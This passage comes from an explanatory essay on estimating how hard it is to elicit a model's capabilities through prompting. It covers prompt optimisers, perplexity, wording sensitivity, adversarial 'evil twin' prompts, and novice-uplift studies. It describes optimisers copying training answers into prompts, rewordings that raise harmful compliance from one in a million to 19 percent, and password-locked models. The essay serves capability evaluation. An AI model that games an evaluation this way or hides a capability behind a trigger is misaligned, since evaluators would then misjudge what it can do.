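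Both methods need examples and a way to score the output. For one question-answering task, Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA 150 training examples and 300 validation examples. Someone had to produce the answers to those examples, and a searcher who can't solve the problems or check a solution might not be able to recognise a prompt that works. The invented prompt E is an extreme case, since it works on the first query but only for someone who already has the answer.

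More detailed feedback can lead to a better prompt with the same number of queries. In the experiments by Lumer and colleagues, GEPA normally received separate comments on each aspect of a report, such as whether a cited page supported the claim. The resulting prompts raised the score on new topics by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GEPA received only an overall number, the score fell by 0.021. Each figure is the average of only two searches, but the difference makes sense because an overall number doesn't show what to fix.

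### Plotting success against budget

The smallest number of queries anyone has needed to find a working prompt is a poor measure of difficulty, because it depends on luck and on how many people have tried. If 100 people search independently and each try has a 1 percent chance of working, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person succeeds on the first try. The minimum would then be one query, even though a typical searcher needs dozens. A curve showing the chance of success for each number of queries avoids this problem.

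When the tries are independent, an evaluator can estimate the whole curve from a single batch. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, worked out how to do this for hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that one try scores at most *y*. All *k* tries must score at most *y* for the best of them to do so, which gives

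$$F_k(y)=F(y)^k$$

If *y* is just below the pass mark, *F*(*y*) is 1 − *s*, and the formula from the start of this section gives the chance that the best try passes. The evaluator can also plot the median best score for each budget, which is the score a typical search would reach.

The curve needs a margin of error. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers using two samples of 25 tries from the same experiments. In one sample, the second classifier seemed likely to overtake the first eventually, while in the other it seemed that it never would. They therefore draw bands that contain the entire curve with a chosen probability, but these bands widen quickly as the budget grows. In an example from *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands based on 48 tries became uninformative for budgets above 8 tries. The researchers extended the curve past 48 tries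 by assuming a particular formula for the scores, but a formula that fits hyperparameters may not fit prompts.

GEPA's tries aren't independent, since each rewrite builds on earlier ones, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole search. She would run many searches with different random seeds at each of several budgets, and score every final prompt on new problems. The curve then shows the share of searches at each budget that ended with a working prompt, counting those that found nothing as failures. A handful of repetitions isn't enough, because three successes in three searches are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Twenty successes in twenty searches raise that lower limit to 86 percent.

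Liu and colleagues plotted average scores instead of success rates. They compared six optimisers, including their own BudgetAPO, on seven tasks. BudgetAPO tests each candidate prompt on only 10 to 30 examples. The results here are for GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 58.8 percent with the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant."

| Optimiser | 100 calls | 250 calls | 350 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
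| BudgetAPO | 64.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| aPSF | 65.0 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| OPRO | 61.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| GEPA | 59.2 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

GEPA appears to achieve almost nothing with 250 calls, but it catches up by 500. It begins by scoring the starting prompt on the whole validation set. For five of the seven tasks that set contained 300 examples, so a budget of fewer than 300 calls runs out before GEPA can accept any change. Across five models, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86 percent of searches with 250 calls. Liu and colleagues emphasise that GEPA needs five times as many calls to match the score BudgetAPO reaches with 100, but another optimiser, aPSF, also matched that score with 100. The small dips in the table are probably noise, since each entry averages only three searches per task.

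A larger budget can also make the final prompt worse. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts for a simple optimiser on maths problems, the validation score rose but the score on new problems fell. With more candidates, one is more likely to score highest by luck on a small validation set.

### When the best prompt looks wrong

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (2025), Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues studied what a search can find when it tries every possible prompt. Trying every prompt is impossible in ordinary language, so they used models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, like a series of coin flips.

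In one experiment, each training sequence came from a coin that landed heads either 20 or 70 percent of the time. The task was to get the model to predict the 70 percent coin. The best prompt is all heads, rather than the more obvious sequence with about 70 percent heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If both coins are equally likely at first, five heads make the odds 525 to 1, while four heads and a tail make them only 56 to 1. The all-heads prompt looks wrong unless you know that the model saw only those two coins in training.

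Even trying every prompt didn't reliably identify the best one. The searcher has to estimate each prompt's quality from a sample, and several prompts may be almost equally good, so a different sample can make a different prompt look best. More data didn't always help. In a harder task, the prompt was a record of eight plays on two slot machines, and the model then had to play well on two new ones. Even with 100,000 simulated games to estimate each prompt's value, the search found a truly best prompt only about 80 percent of the time. The best prompts mostly showed a player sticking with the machine that paid out, and they worked better than records of an expert player.

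Wenliang and colleagues call the binary tasks a drastic simplification of language. They also ran a smaller test on real language models, where the best prompt was the one that most improved the prediction of positive or negative film reviews. Choosing the best candidate prompt was very unreliable with 250 reviews, and took about 1,700 to get right half the time.

These results matter less to an evaluator than they might seem to, because she needs only a prompt that passes the success rule, and one is easier to find if many prompts are nearly as good as the best. But a search limited to sensible-looking prompts may miss good ones, and the best prompt found in a single search shouldn't count as the best for that model.

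### Costs change when the method changes

The effort one method needs to find a prompt is only an upper bound on the effort required, because another method may need less. Chen compared GEPA with a much simpler procedure in which a language model sees a few random examples, writes a prompt and keeps it if it beats the current best on validation examples. The model never reads an explanation of its failures. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this procedure matched GEPA's average score of 61.1 percent over six tasks with 55 percent fewer rollouts. It cost an average of $7.70 per task, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. Although the averages matched, GEPA did six points better on one question-answering task and the simpler procedure did five points better on fact-checking. Most of the results come from single searches.

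The simpler procedure follows a method from 2022, so the estimated number of queries needed to find a prompt can fall just because someone tries an older idea. It can also fall when a better model writes the candidate prompts. A statement such as "finding this prompt takes 5,000 queries" should therefore include the date, the search method and the name of the model that wrote the candidates.

Better search methods don't help an outsider who has to guess the invented password D, because wrong guesses give no hint. Guesses can only get cheaper or faster.

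### Optimisers that write down the answers

An optimiser that can read the training examples may copy their answers into the prompt. GEPA's standard instructions tell the rewriting model to include niche facts about the task. When Lumer and colleagues inspected their winning prompt, nearly half of it consisted of training questions with their answers and sources.

This answer key didn't help. The optimised prompt raised the score by 0.090 on the questions it contained and by 0.079 on 500 questions about new topics, so the improvement seems to have come from general rules, such as checking that a cited page supports the claim. But an answer key could add little here, because the system already answered 92 percent of those training questions correctly and most of the remaining score depended on citations. Putting answers in the prompt could make a large difference on a maths test that scores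 only the final answer.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which an unrestricted optimiser found guidelines that made the prompt writer enforce the reference answer. The researchers limited the overlap between prompt and answer, but this missed paraphrases and prompts that contained only the conclusion. They also rejected prompts with phrases that typically introduce an answer.

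If a prompt contains the solution, the number of queries doesn't measure the work of solving the problem. The evaluator can check for this by testing the prompt on new problems and by comparing the information in the prompt with the information in the answers, as described earlier.

### Finding a prompt and copying it

Even a correct estimate of the effort needed to find a prompt applies only to the first person who finds it. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had optimised for that model. A GPT-4.1 Mini user could therefore get about three quarters of the gain without any search.

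Copying a prompt works less well when the task changes. Liu and colleagues tested prompts optimised for each of five tasks on all five. On average, a prompt raised the score by 7.1 points on its own task and lowered it by 0.3 on the others, although prompts optimised for either of two instruction-following tasks improved scores on both.

For the five invented prompts, the two costs are very different:

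| Invented prompt | Cost of finding it | Cost of using a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A (work step by step) | A few tries by someone with a little experience | Typing a short phrase |
| B (worked examples) | An afternoon for a maths teacher | Pasting 600 tokens |
| C (meaningless string) | A long automatic search with scored problems | Pasting 10 tokens |
| D (password) | About 154 million guesses for an outsider | Typing six letters |
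| E (contains the answer) | Solving the problem | Pasting the text, which helps only with that problem |

An evaluator should therefore report both costs. The discovery cost matters while nobody has found the prompt, or while those who have found it keep it secret. If someone posts the invented prompt C online, anyone who reads the post can use it with one query, however long the original search took.

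## Measuring how far a prompt is from natural phrasing

Someone who can't copy a working prompt has to write one, and people write in ordinary language. A prompt that sounds like something a person would type is therefore usually easier to find than a meaningless string of the same length. An evaluator can measure how natural a prompt is by calculating its probability under a second language model, called the *reference model*.

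### Surprisal and perplexity

The *surprisal* of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. To score a whole prompt, the evaluator runs it through the reference model, reads off the probability of each token given everything before it, and adds up the surprisals. For a prompt *u* of *k* tokens that follows a context *c*,

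$$S(u)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2 P(u_i\mid c,u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

*Perplexity* converts the average surprisal per token back into a number of options:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u)=2^{S(u)/k}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking one of eight equally likely tokens. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". If a model gives each colour a probability of one third, the text has a perplexity of 3 and a total surprisal of 7.9 bits. If it instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each, the perplexity falls to 1.89 and the surprisal to 4.6 bits.

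Here are invented figures for three of the invented prompts. They replace the earlier estimates, which came from counting characters and tokens.

| Invented prompt | Tokens | Perplexity | Bits per token | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (work step by step) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 24 bits |
| B (worked examples) | 600 | 6 | 2.58 | 1,551 bits |
| C (meaningless string) | 10 | 20,000 | 14.3 | 143 bits |

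Perplexity ranks C as by far the least natural of the three and B as the most natural, but total surprisal ranks B as the least natural. Perplexity doesn't account for length, so it doesn't reflect the extra work of coming up with 600 tokens rather than eight. Total surprisal overstates the difficulty of long prompts because it measures the chance of writing exactly this text, and any particular page of text is extremely unlikely.

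But other worked examples would do just as well as the one in B. If 1,540 of B's 1,551 bits only determine which of many equally good examples the teacher uses, the chance of writing some prompt of this kind is 2⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000.

### Choosing the reference model and the context

Both numbers depend on the reference model. *N-gram Language Models* compares three simple models on the same 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109.

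Perplexities can also be compared only between models with the same vocabulary. If one tokenizer splits a prompt with 24 bits of total surprisal into eight tokens and another splits it into six, the perplexity is 8 for the first and 16 for the second. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compared 19 language models, found that differences in tokenization changed perplexity by up to 21.6 percent. Total surprisal largely avoids this problem because it isn't divided by the number of tokens.

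The reference model should be trained on the kind of text that the searchers write. A model trained only on newspapers would make a hurried, misspelt request look more unusual than it is. A chat assistant may also be a poor choice, because its post-training mostly teaches it to write replies rather than users' messages.

Context can matter even more. Suppose the invented prompt A has 24 bits on a blank page but 12 after a user has written "I need help with a maths problem", which makes it 4,096 times as likely. If the context already contains the invented prompt C, as a forum thread about that string would, the reference model may predict a second copy almost perfectly. This can also happen if someone posts C online and the reference model later trains on the post. C would then be measured as natural, although it would still be gibberish to anyone who hadn't seen it.

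A low perplexity also doesn't mean that anyone would write the prompt for the task at hand. Suppose a search finds that a 40-token quotation from Shakespeare improves the maths scores. The first few words might have 30 bits of surprisal because nobody expects Shakespeare in a maths request, but the rest might add only 4 bits in total because the quotation is so well known. Its perplexity would be about 1.8, far lower than A's or B's. The total surprisal is more informative here, since it shows that the quotation, at 34 bits, is about a thousand times less likely than A, at 24 bits.

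### Edits, embeddings and paraphrases

An evaluator can also directly measure the distance between a prompt and ordinary prompts. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It takes little compute and needs no reference model, but it is a poor measure of how much a change affects meaning. For example, putting "don't" in front of the invented prompt A takes only a few keystrokes but reverses its meaning.

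*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy drops when a prompt changes but the correct answer stays the same. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces and split words. Padding added characters such as quotation marks or newlines around the prompt, and paraphrases reworded the question. The table gives the drop in percentage points under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

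| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A full rewording usually changes far more characters than a few typos do, yet it did less harm to every model in the table. This may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording and so make the question easier.

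*Embedding distance* is meant to measure difference in meaning. A separate embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the evaluator measures how far the prompt is from the nearest one in a log of real users' prompts. This handles paraphrases better than edit distance. But embedding models are trained on little gibberish, so the model may place the invented prompt C almost arbitrarily. For example, if C contained the token "equation", it might be placed near real maths requests.

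Prompts with the same meaning can also have different effects. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule and gave it a tool that counts them. With four of five wordings, the model called the tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Any sensible embedding would place all five wordings close together.

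The third option is to reword a working prompt many times and report the *share of paraphrases that work*. If 45 of 50 paraphrases of the invented prompt A pass the success rule, a user needs the idea but not the exact words. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) refines this approach by testing programming prompts and variants at several distances from the original, to show how quickly performance falls as the variants get further away.

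This share indicates how precisely a searcher has to word the idea, but not how likely she is to think of it. It is undefined for C, which has no meaning to preserve. It also depends on who writes and checks the paraphrases. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two judges had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, was natural English and changed the wording substantially. One paraphrase describes "a healthy adult English springer spaniel dressed in its regular waterproof walking coat", which is correct English but not something many people would type.

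For a task that the model fails, a related measure is how much its answers change between paraphrases of the prompt. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) calls this sensitivity. Higher sensitivity suggests that a better wording is more likely to help.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive to wording

The best-known evidence on wording comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The study varied only the layout of prompts that contained worked examples, such as capitalization, the separator after a label like "Passage", and the numbering style. For each of 53 tasks, it compared the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. In a larger test of GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. *Prompt-agnostic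 Language Models* (2026), which reviews this early work, cites another result in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart.

Some of these gaps probably came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues treated the allowed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, though the model might have written something else. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared such scoring rules with a language model that judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with rule-based scoring and 0.5 with the judge.

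In an extreme example from *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), 85 percent of Phi-4's outputs began with a formatting mark when the prompt asked for JSON, a data format. The scoring software could read only 2.8 percent of the outputs, and the measured accuracy was 0.7 percent. An evaluator who had already chosen a success rule that ignores layout would not have mistaken the low score for a lack of knowledge.

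Better scoring doesn't remove the effect of wording on individual questions. When people checked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, the answers under all twelve templates received the same verdict on only 73 percent of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 percent. A stable average can hide many questions that the model gets right under one wording and wrong under another. This matters a lot to an evaluator who needs to know whether a model will answer a particular dangerous question.

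More recent tests have had mixed results. Across 262 matched prompts, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift in what any of four models chose to protect when the prompts were paraphrased. But in *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's outputs are, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Mistral Large 4 was the most sensitive model tested, and each average comes from only ten responses.

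Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost more than five points when they paraphrased the questions, but Ku found almost no difference between prompts for the same model. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Ku changed the instructions around each question rather than the question itself, and Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

More reasoning may not make models much less sensitive to a prompt's wording or format. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, the average drop under the most harmful word-level changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) asked three open models to rate texts on scales with different ranges and formats. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level barely reduced the effect of the scale. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category when the range changed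 rose from 19.1 to 22.0 percent.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity to phrasing either. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in those fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt contained examples. But they measured sensitivity inside the model, as changes in how combinations of words contribute to the right answer's score, and most of the important contributions were unstable even when the output stayed the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared accuracy across prompts for ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that sensitivity did not fall with size. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that on questions about images, the larger Qwen model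 varied less between prompt formats than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model varied more.

The trend over time also differs between developers. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning help newer GPT models only a little or hurt them, while newer Qwen models still benefit, often more than older Qwen models did.

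Some of the apparent sensitivity may come from models having memorised the questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a popular general-knowledge test, and only one did better. Scores fell less on newer tests, possibly because fewer of their questions had appeared in training data.

A prompt's wording can also affect whether a model calls its tools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the gap in accuracy between two models changed across five wordings. For questions about molecules, the median change was 17 points when the models could call tools through plain text, but 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's output. The models could use the output about equally well under every wording, but some wordings made them less likely to call the tool. This effect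 was no longer detectable when three of the models used their built-in format for calling tools.

The gaps of 50 points or more from 2023 are a bad guide to current models when the scoring is sensible. But an evaluator should still try several wordings when the task is open-ended, when the model is small or has to decide when to use a tool, or when the result for a single question matters.

### Meaningless prompts that act like natural ones

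All of these tests compare sensible prompts with each other. Strings like the invented prompt C are much further from ordinary language, but they can affect a model in much the same way as an ordinary request.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from natural prompts such as "Describe the star formation process." They sampled 100 outputs for each and used greedy coordinate gradient to find a string that made those outputs as probable as possible. To compare the string *p* with the original *p\**, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both prompts produce the same distribution of outputs *d*:

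$$d_{KL}(p^*\|p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

For the star prompt, the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the 100 outputs alone, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The gibberish was therefore closer to the original in its effect than the natural question was. The optimised string came closer than GPT-4's guess for 92 of 100 prompts when the search started from that guess, but for only 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens.

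This shows that a prompt's effect can differ from what its meaning would suggest, but it doesn't fairly compare gibberish with good paraphrases, because GPT-4 had to guess the original prompt without seeing it. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed a prompt about a garden and left out the number two.

Melamed and colleagues optimised the garbled strings on Vicuna, but many also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to Gemini Pro's responses for 75 of 100 strings, to its own for 62 and to Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. These models are outdated, and current ones may respond differently.

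In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) collected 208 such strings, each ten tokens long, that made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73 percent of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They could almost never remove the last token, which often led naturally into the continuation. Some of the other tokens were keywords loosely related to the topic that only similar words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace.

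So an odd string may be partly a rough version of a normal request and partly padding that the search added to fill its ten slots. The invented prompt C, for example, might contain a few words that suggest careful calculation, surrounded by padding.

But Melamed et al. and Rakotonirina et al. both started from natural text and searched for a strange equivalent, so a natural equivalent already existed. Neither study tested whether a strange string found by a search always has a natural equivalent. It need not have one, since a developer can train a model to respond only to a random password.

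### Finding the nearest natural prompt that works

A search that ignores naturalness will usually return something unnatural, because there are far more meaningless strings than sentences. The oddness of its result therefore says more about the search than about the model. What the evaluator wants to know is how natural a working prompt can be:

$$d(M)=\min\{\,S(u):\ u \text{ passes the success rule on } M\,\}$$

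Every working prompt gives an upper bound on this distance. If an evaluator had found only the invented prompt C, she would report a distance of at most 143 bits. But the invented prompt A works on the same model, so the true distance is at most 24 bits, and C's perplexity of 20,000 does not change that bound.

An evaluator who has found a string like C should therefore look for a more natural replacement before reporting a distance. She can delete the tokens that do nothing, swap the fillers for likelier words, and write plain requests around the keywords that remain. She can also repeat the search with a penalty for unlikely text, by minimising

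$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)\;-\;\gamma\log P(p)$$

where the $d_i$ are *n* examples of the desired output and a larger γ favours more natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues tried this penalty, although their paper prints the last term with a plus sign, which would reward unlikely prompts. The resulting strings were more fluent but usually matched the original prompt less closely. An evaluator can often accept that loss, since she only needs a prompt that passes the success rule.

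Even the smallest surprisal can mislead when only one exact text works. The invented password D, six random letters, has a surprisal of at least about 28 bits on average, only 4 bits more than A. But A is far easier to reach because many other wordings of the same request would also work. If a million of them were each as likely as A, the chance of writing one of them would be about 1 in 17, compared with 1 in 309 million or less for D, which has no alternative wording.

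## Estimating the chance that users would write a working prompt

A reference model's estimate of how likely a wording is, such as the 1 in 17 for the invented prompt A and its variants, is a guess about what people write. An evaluator who wants to know what a particular group would get out of a model can study the people themselves. For each prompt, she takes the probability that a member of the group would write it for the task, multiplies it by the model's success rate under that prompt, and adds up the results:

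$$\rho(G)=\sum_{u} P_G(u)\,s(u)$$

Here $P_G(u)$ is the probability that a member of group *G* writes prompt *u*, and $s(u)$ is the success rate of that prompt. The distribution $P_G$ is the group's *prompt population*, and ρ(*G*) is the success rate the group would see if each member made one attempt. The average in *The Master Key Hypothesis* has a similar form, but here the distribution has to describe the prompts real people would write.

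An average success rate of 50 percent could mean that every prompt works half the time, or that half the users write a prompt that always works and the rest write one that never does. Under the 80 percent rule for the invented maths task, nobody has an eliciting prompt in the first case and half the users have one in the second. The share of users whose prompts pass the rule is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

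### Counting kinds of prompt

In practice, the sum can't run over exact texts, because no log of user prompts will contain the exact text of the invented prompt B. But other worked examples would work just as well, and users often give examples. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* analysed 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai and found that users provided examples of what a good result looks like in 41.1 percent of them. That figure covers every kind of task, and a sample paragraph in the right style would presumably count, so the share of people who would write out solved maths problems is probably much lower.

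An evaluator can sort the prompts into classes, estimate how often the group uses each class *c*, and measure the average success rate $\bar s_G(c)$ of the prompts that the group writes in it:

$$\rho(G)=\sum_{c} P_G(c)\,\bar s_G(c)$$

With invented figures for two groups, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of prompt | Success rate | Share of beginners | Share of skilled users |
|---|---|---|---|
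| The problem alone | 20% | 88% | 30% |
| A request to work step by step, like A | 85% | 10% | 40% |
| Worked examples, like B | 90% | 2% | 30% |

The model's success rate is 28 percent for the beginners and 67 percent for the skilled users. Twelve percent of beginners and 70 percent of skilled users write a prompt that passes the 80 percent rule. The invented prompt C adds nothing to either total because nobody would write it. The invented password D also adds nothing when outsiders use the locked copy, for the same reason. The evaluator should leave out any users who supply the answer themselves, as in the invented prompt E.

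The average for a class of prompts can hide large differences between wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, and estimated how often several models would comply. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the most effective of the 25 rewordings, which meant much the same thing, it was 19 percent. An evaluator who tests one wording per class could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude, so she needs a random sample of the wordings that the group uses.

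### Whose prompts, and how many tries

The first choice is which group of users the estimate covers. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people with different levels of expertise took an exam with help from an AI assistant. Novices' queries were closer to the exam questions, often word for word, although participants were told not to copy and paste. Experts mainly used the assistant to check their own answers. On the invented maths task, beginners who behaved like these novices would mostly send only the problem, the one kind of prompt in the table that usually fails.

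The evaluator also has to decide whether a use is one message or a whole conversation. Anthropic found that users iterated and refined in 85.7 percent of the conversations, so a single message is often the wrong unit. A user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so the evaluator can't simply draw a list of prompts in advance.

She also can't get from one try to several by assuming that the tries are independent. Suppose that half the users never think of asking for step-by-step work, so that they always fail, while each try by the other half works 40 percent of the time. The average success rate per try is 20 percent. If all tries were independent, 67 percent of users would succeed within five tries. The true figure is

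$$\tfrac12\,(1-0.6^5)\approx 46\%$$

because the first half keep making the same mistake.

Several tries help only if the user can recognise success. A programmer can run the code a model wrote and see whether it works. Someone who gets three different answers to a maths problem may be no better off if they can't tell which one is right. To measure what people can do with a model, the evaluator should score what the user ends up with, not the best answer the model produced.

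Finally, users share prompts. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) exam 26,958 transcripts sampled from WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In 4,335 of them, about 16 percent, users had pasted variations of one prompt for writing instructions for the image generator Midjourney. The prompt went viral in 2023 and had almost disappeared from the data by October 2024. It seems to have worked badly with the models of the time, so a prompt's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

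An estimate of ρ needs a date because sharing prompts can quickly change what a group writes. It also needs a wider margin of error than it would if the transcripts were independent, since people who paste the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

### Learning from logs

Real logs record what people type outside experiments. WildChat's operators gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. Potts and Sudhof drew on a part of WildChat that contains about 3.2 million conversations from April 2023 to August 2025.

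These users chose to take part, and the newest model they used was GPT-4.1-mini, so today's users may be different people with different habits. The number of transcripts can also differ greatly from the number of people. Another 1,654 transcripts in the sample came from what looks like one automated group chat in an online game, and Potts and Sudhof estimate that the full collection contains more than 200,000 of these. They also used the subset of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations. That is sensible for studying ordinary use, but an evaluator studying how people ask for dangerous help would lack many of the prompts she needs.

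A log doesn't record whether the user succeeded, so someone has to judge that afterwards. Potts and Sudhof used language models for this. One model rated how skilled the user seemed in each transcript and how complex the task was, and others looked for signs of failure. After removing the Midjourney and group-chat transcripts, they found failures in 64 percent of transcripts from the most skilled users and 24 percent of transcripts from the least skilled.

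Skilled users attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for less skilled users. In a regression that controlled for complexity and conversation length, greater skill was associated with more success. The raw failure rates are therefore a bad estimate of how well each group can use the model. For a fair comparison, both groups would need to attempt the same task.

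The least skilled users' failures were also harder to see. In 85.6 percent of them, nothing in the conversation openly showed that something had gone wrong, compared with 22.1 percent for the most skilled users. An evaluator who counted only complaints and corrections would overestimate how well the least skilled users were doing. But the study's ratings are partly circular, because correcting the model counts toward a user's skill rating and also makes the failure visible.

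### People using a model and the model alone

An evaluator who recruits participants can set the task and knows the right answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

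The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

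The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using a model. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3 percent of the time on average. Participants using them were right less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

The drop from the first row to the second comes largely from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

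The drop from the second row to the third is at least as large for every model, and it happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. Part of this drop is due to the scoring, which required only one relevant condition, so a participant could have scored much higher by copying down every suggestion. Still, an evaluator who counted a success whenever the model mentioned a relevant condition would have reported roughly double the rate that participants achieved.

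Bean and colleagues collected these data in autumn 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the size of the gap could be quite different now.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in much longer sessions, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices answered difficult biology questions with or without access to several language models. Access raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. But on a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253.

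The models in that comparison had received the question without worked examples, so finding a clever prompt wasn't the novices' main problem. Most novices tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Some may have doubted correct answers and abandoned them. Novices with models beat the best model alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 0.278 to 0.211, but a few participants had found questions from that test posted online. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, too few to generalize much from the exact scores to other novices.

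People who use a model more may not get better results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to language models didn't improve completion of the main series of tasks, although few people in either group completed it. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. The researchers suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than people gained from four hours of training. Another possible explanation is that people used the models more when they were stuck.

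### Replacing people with simulated users

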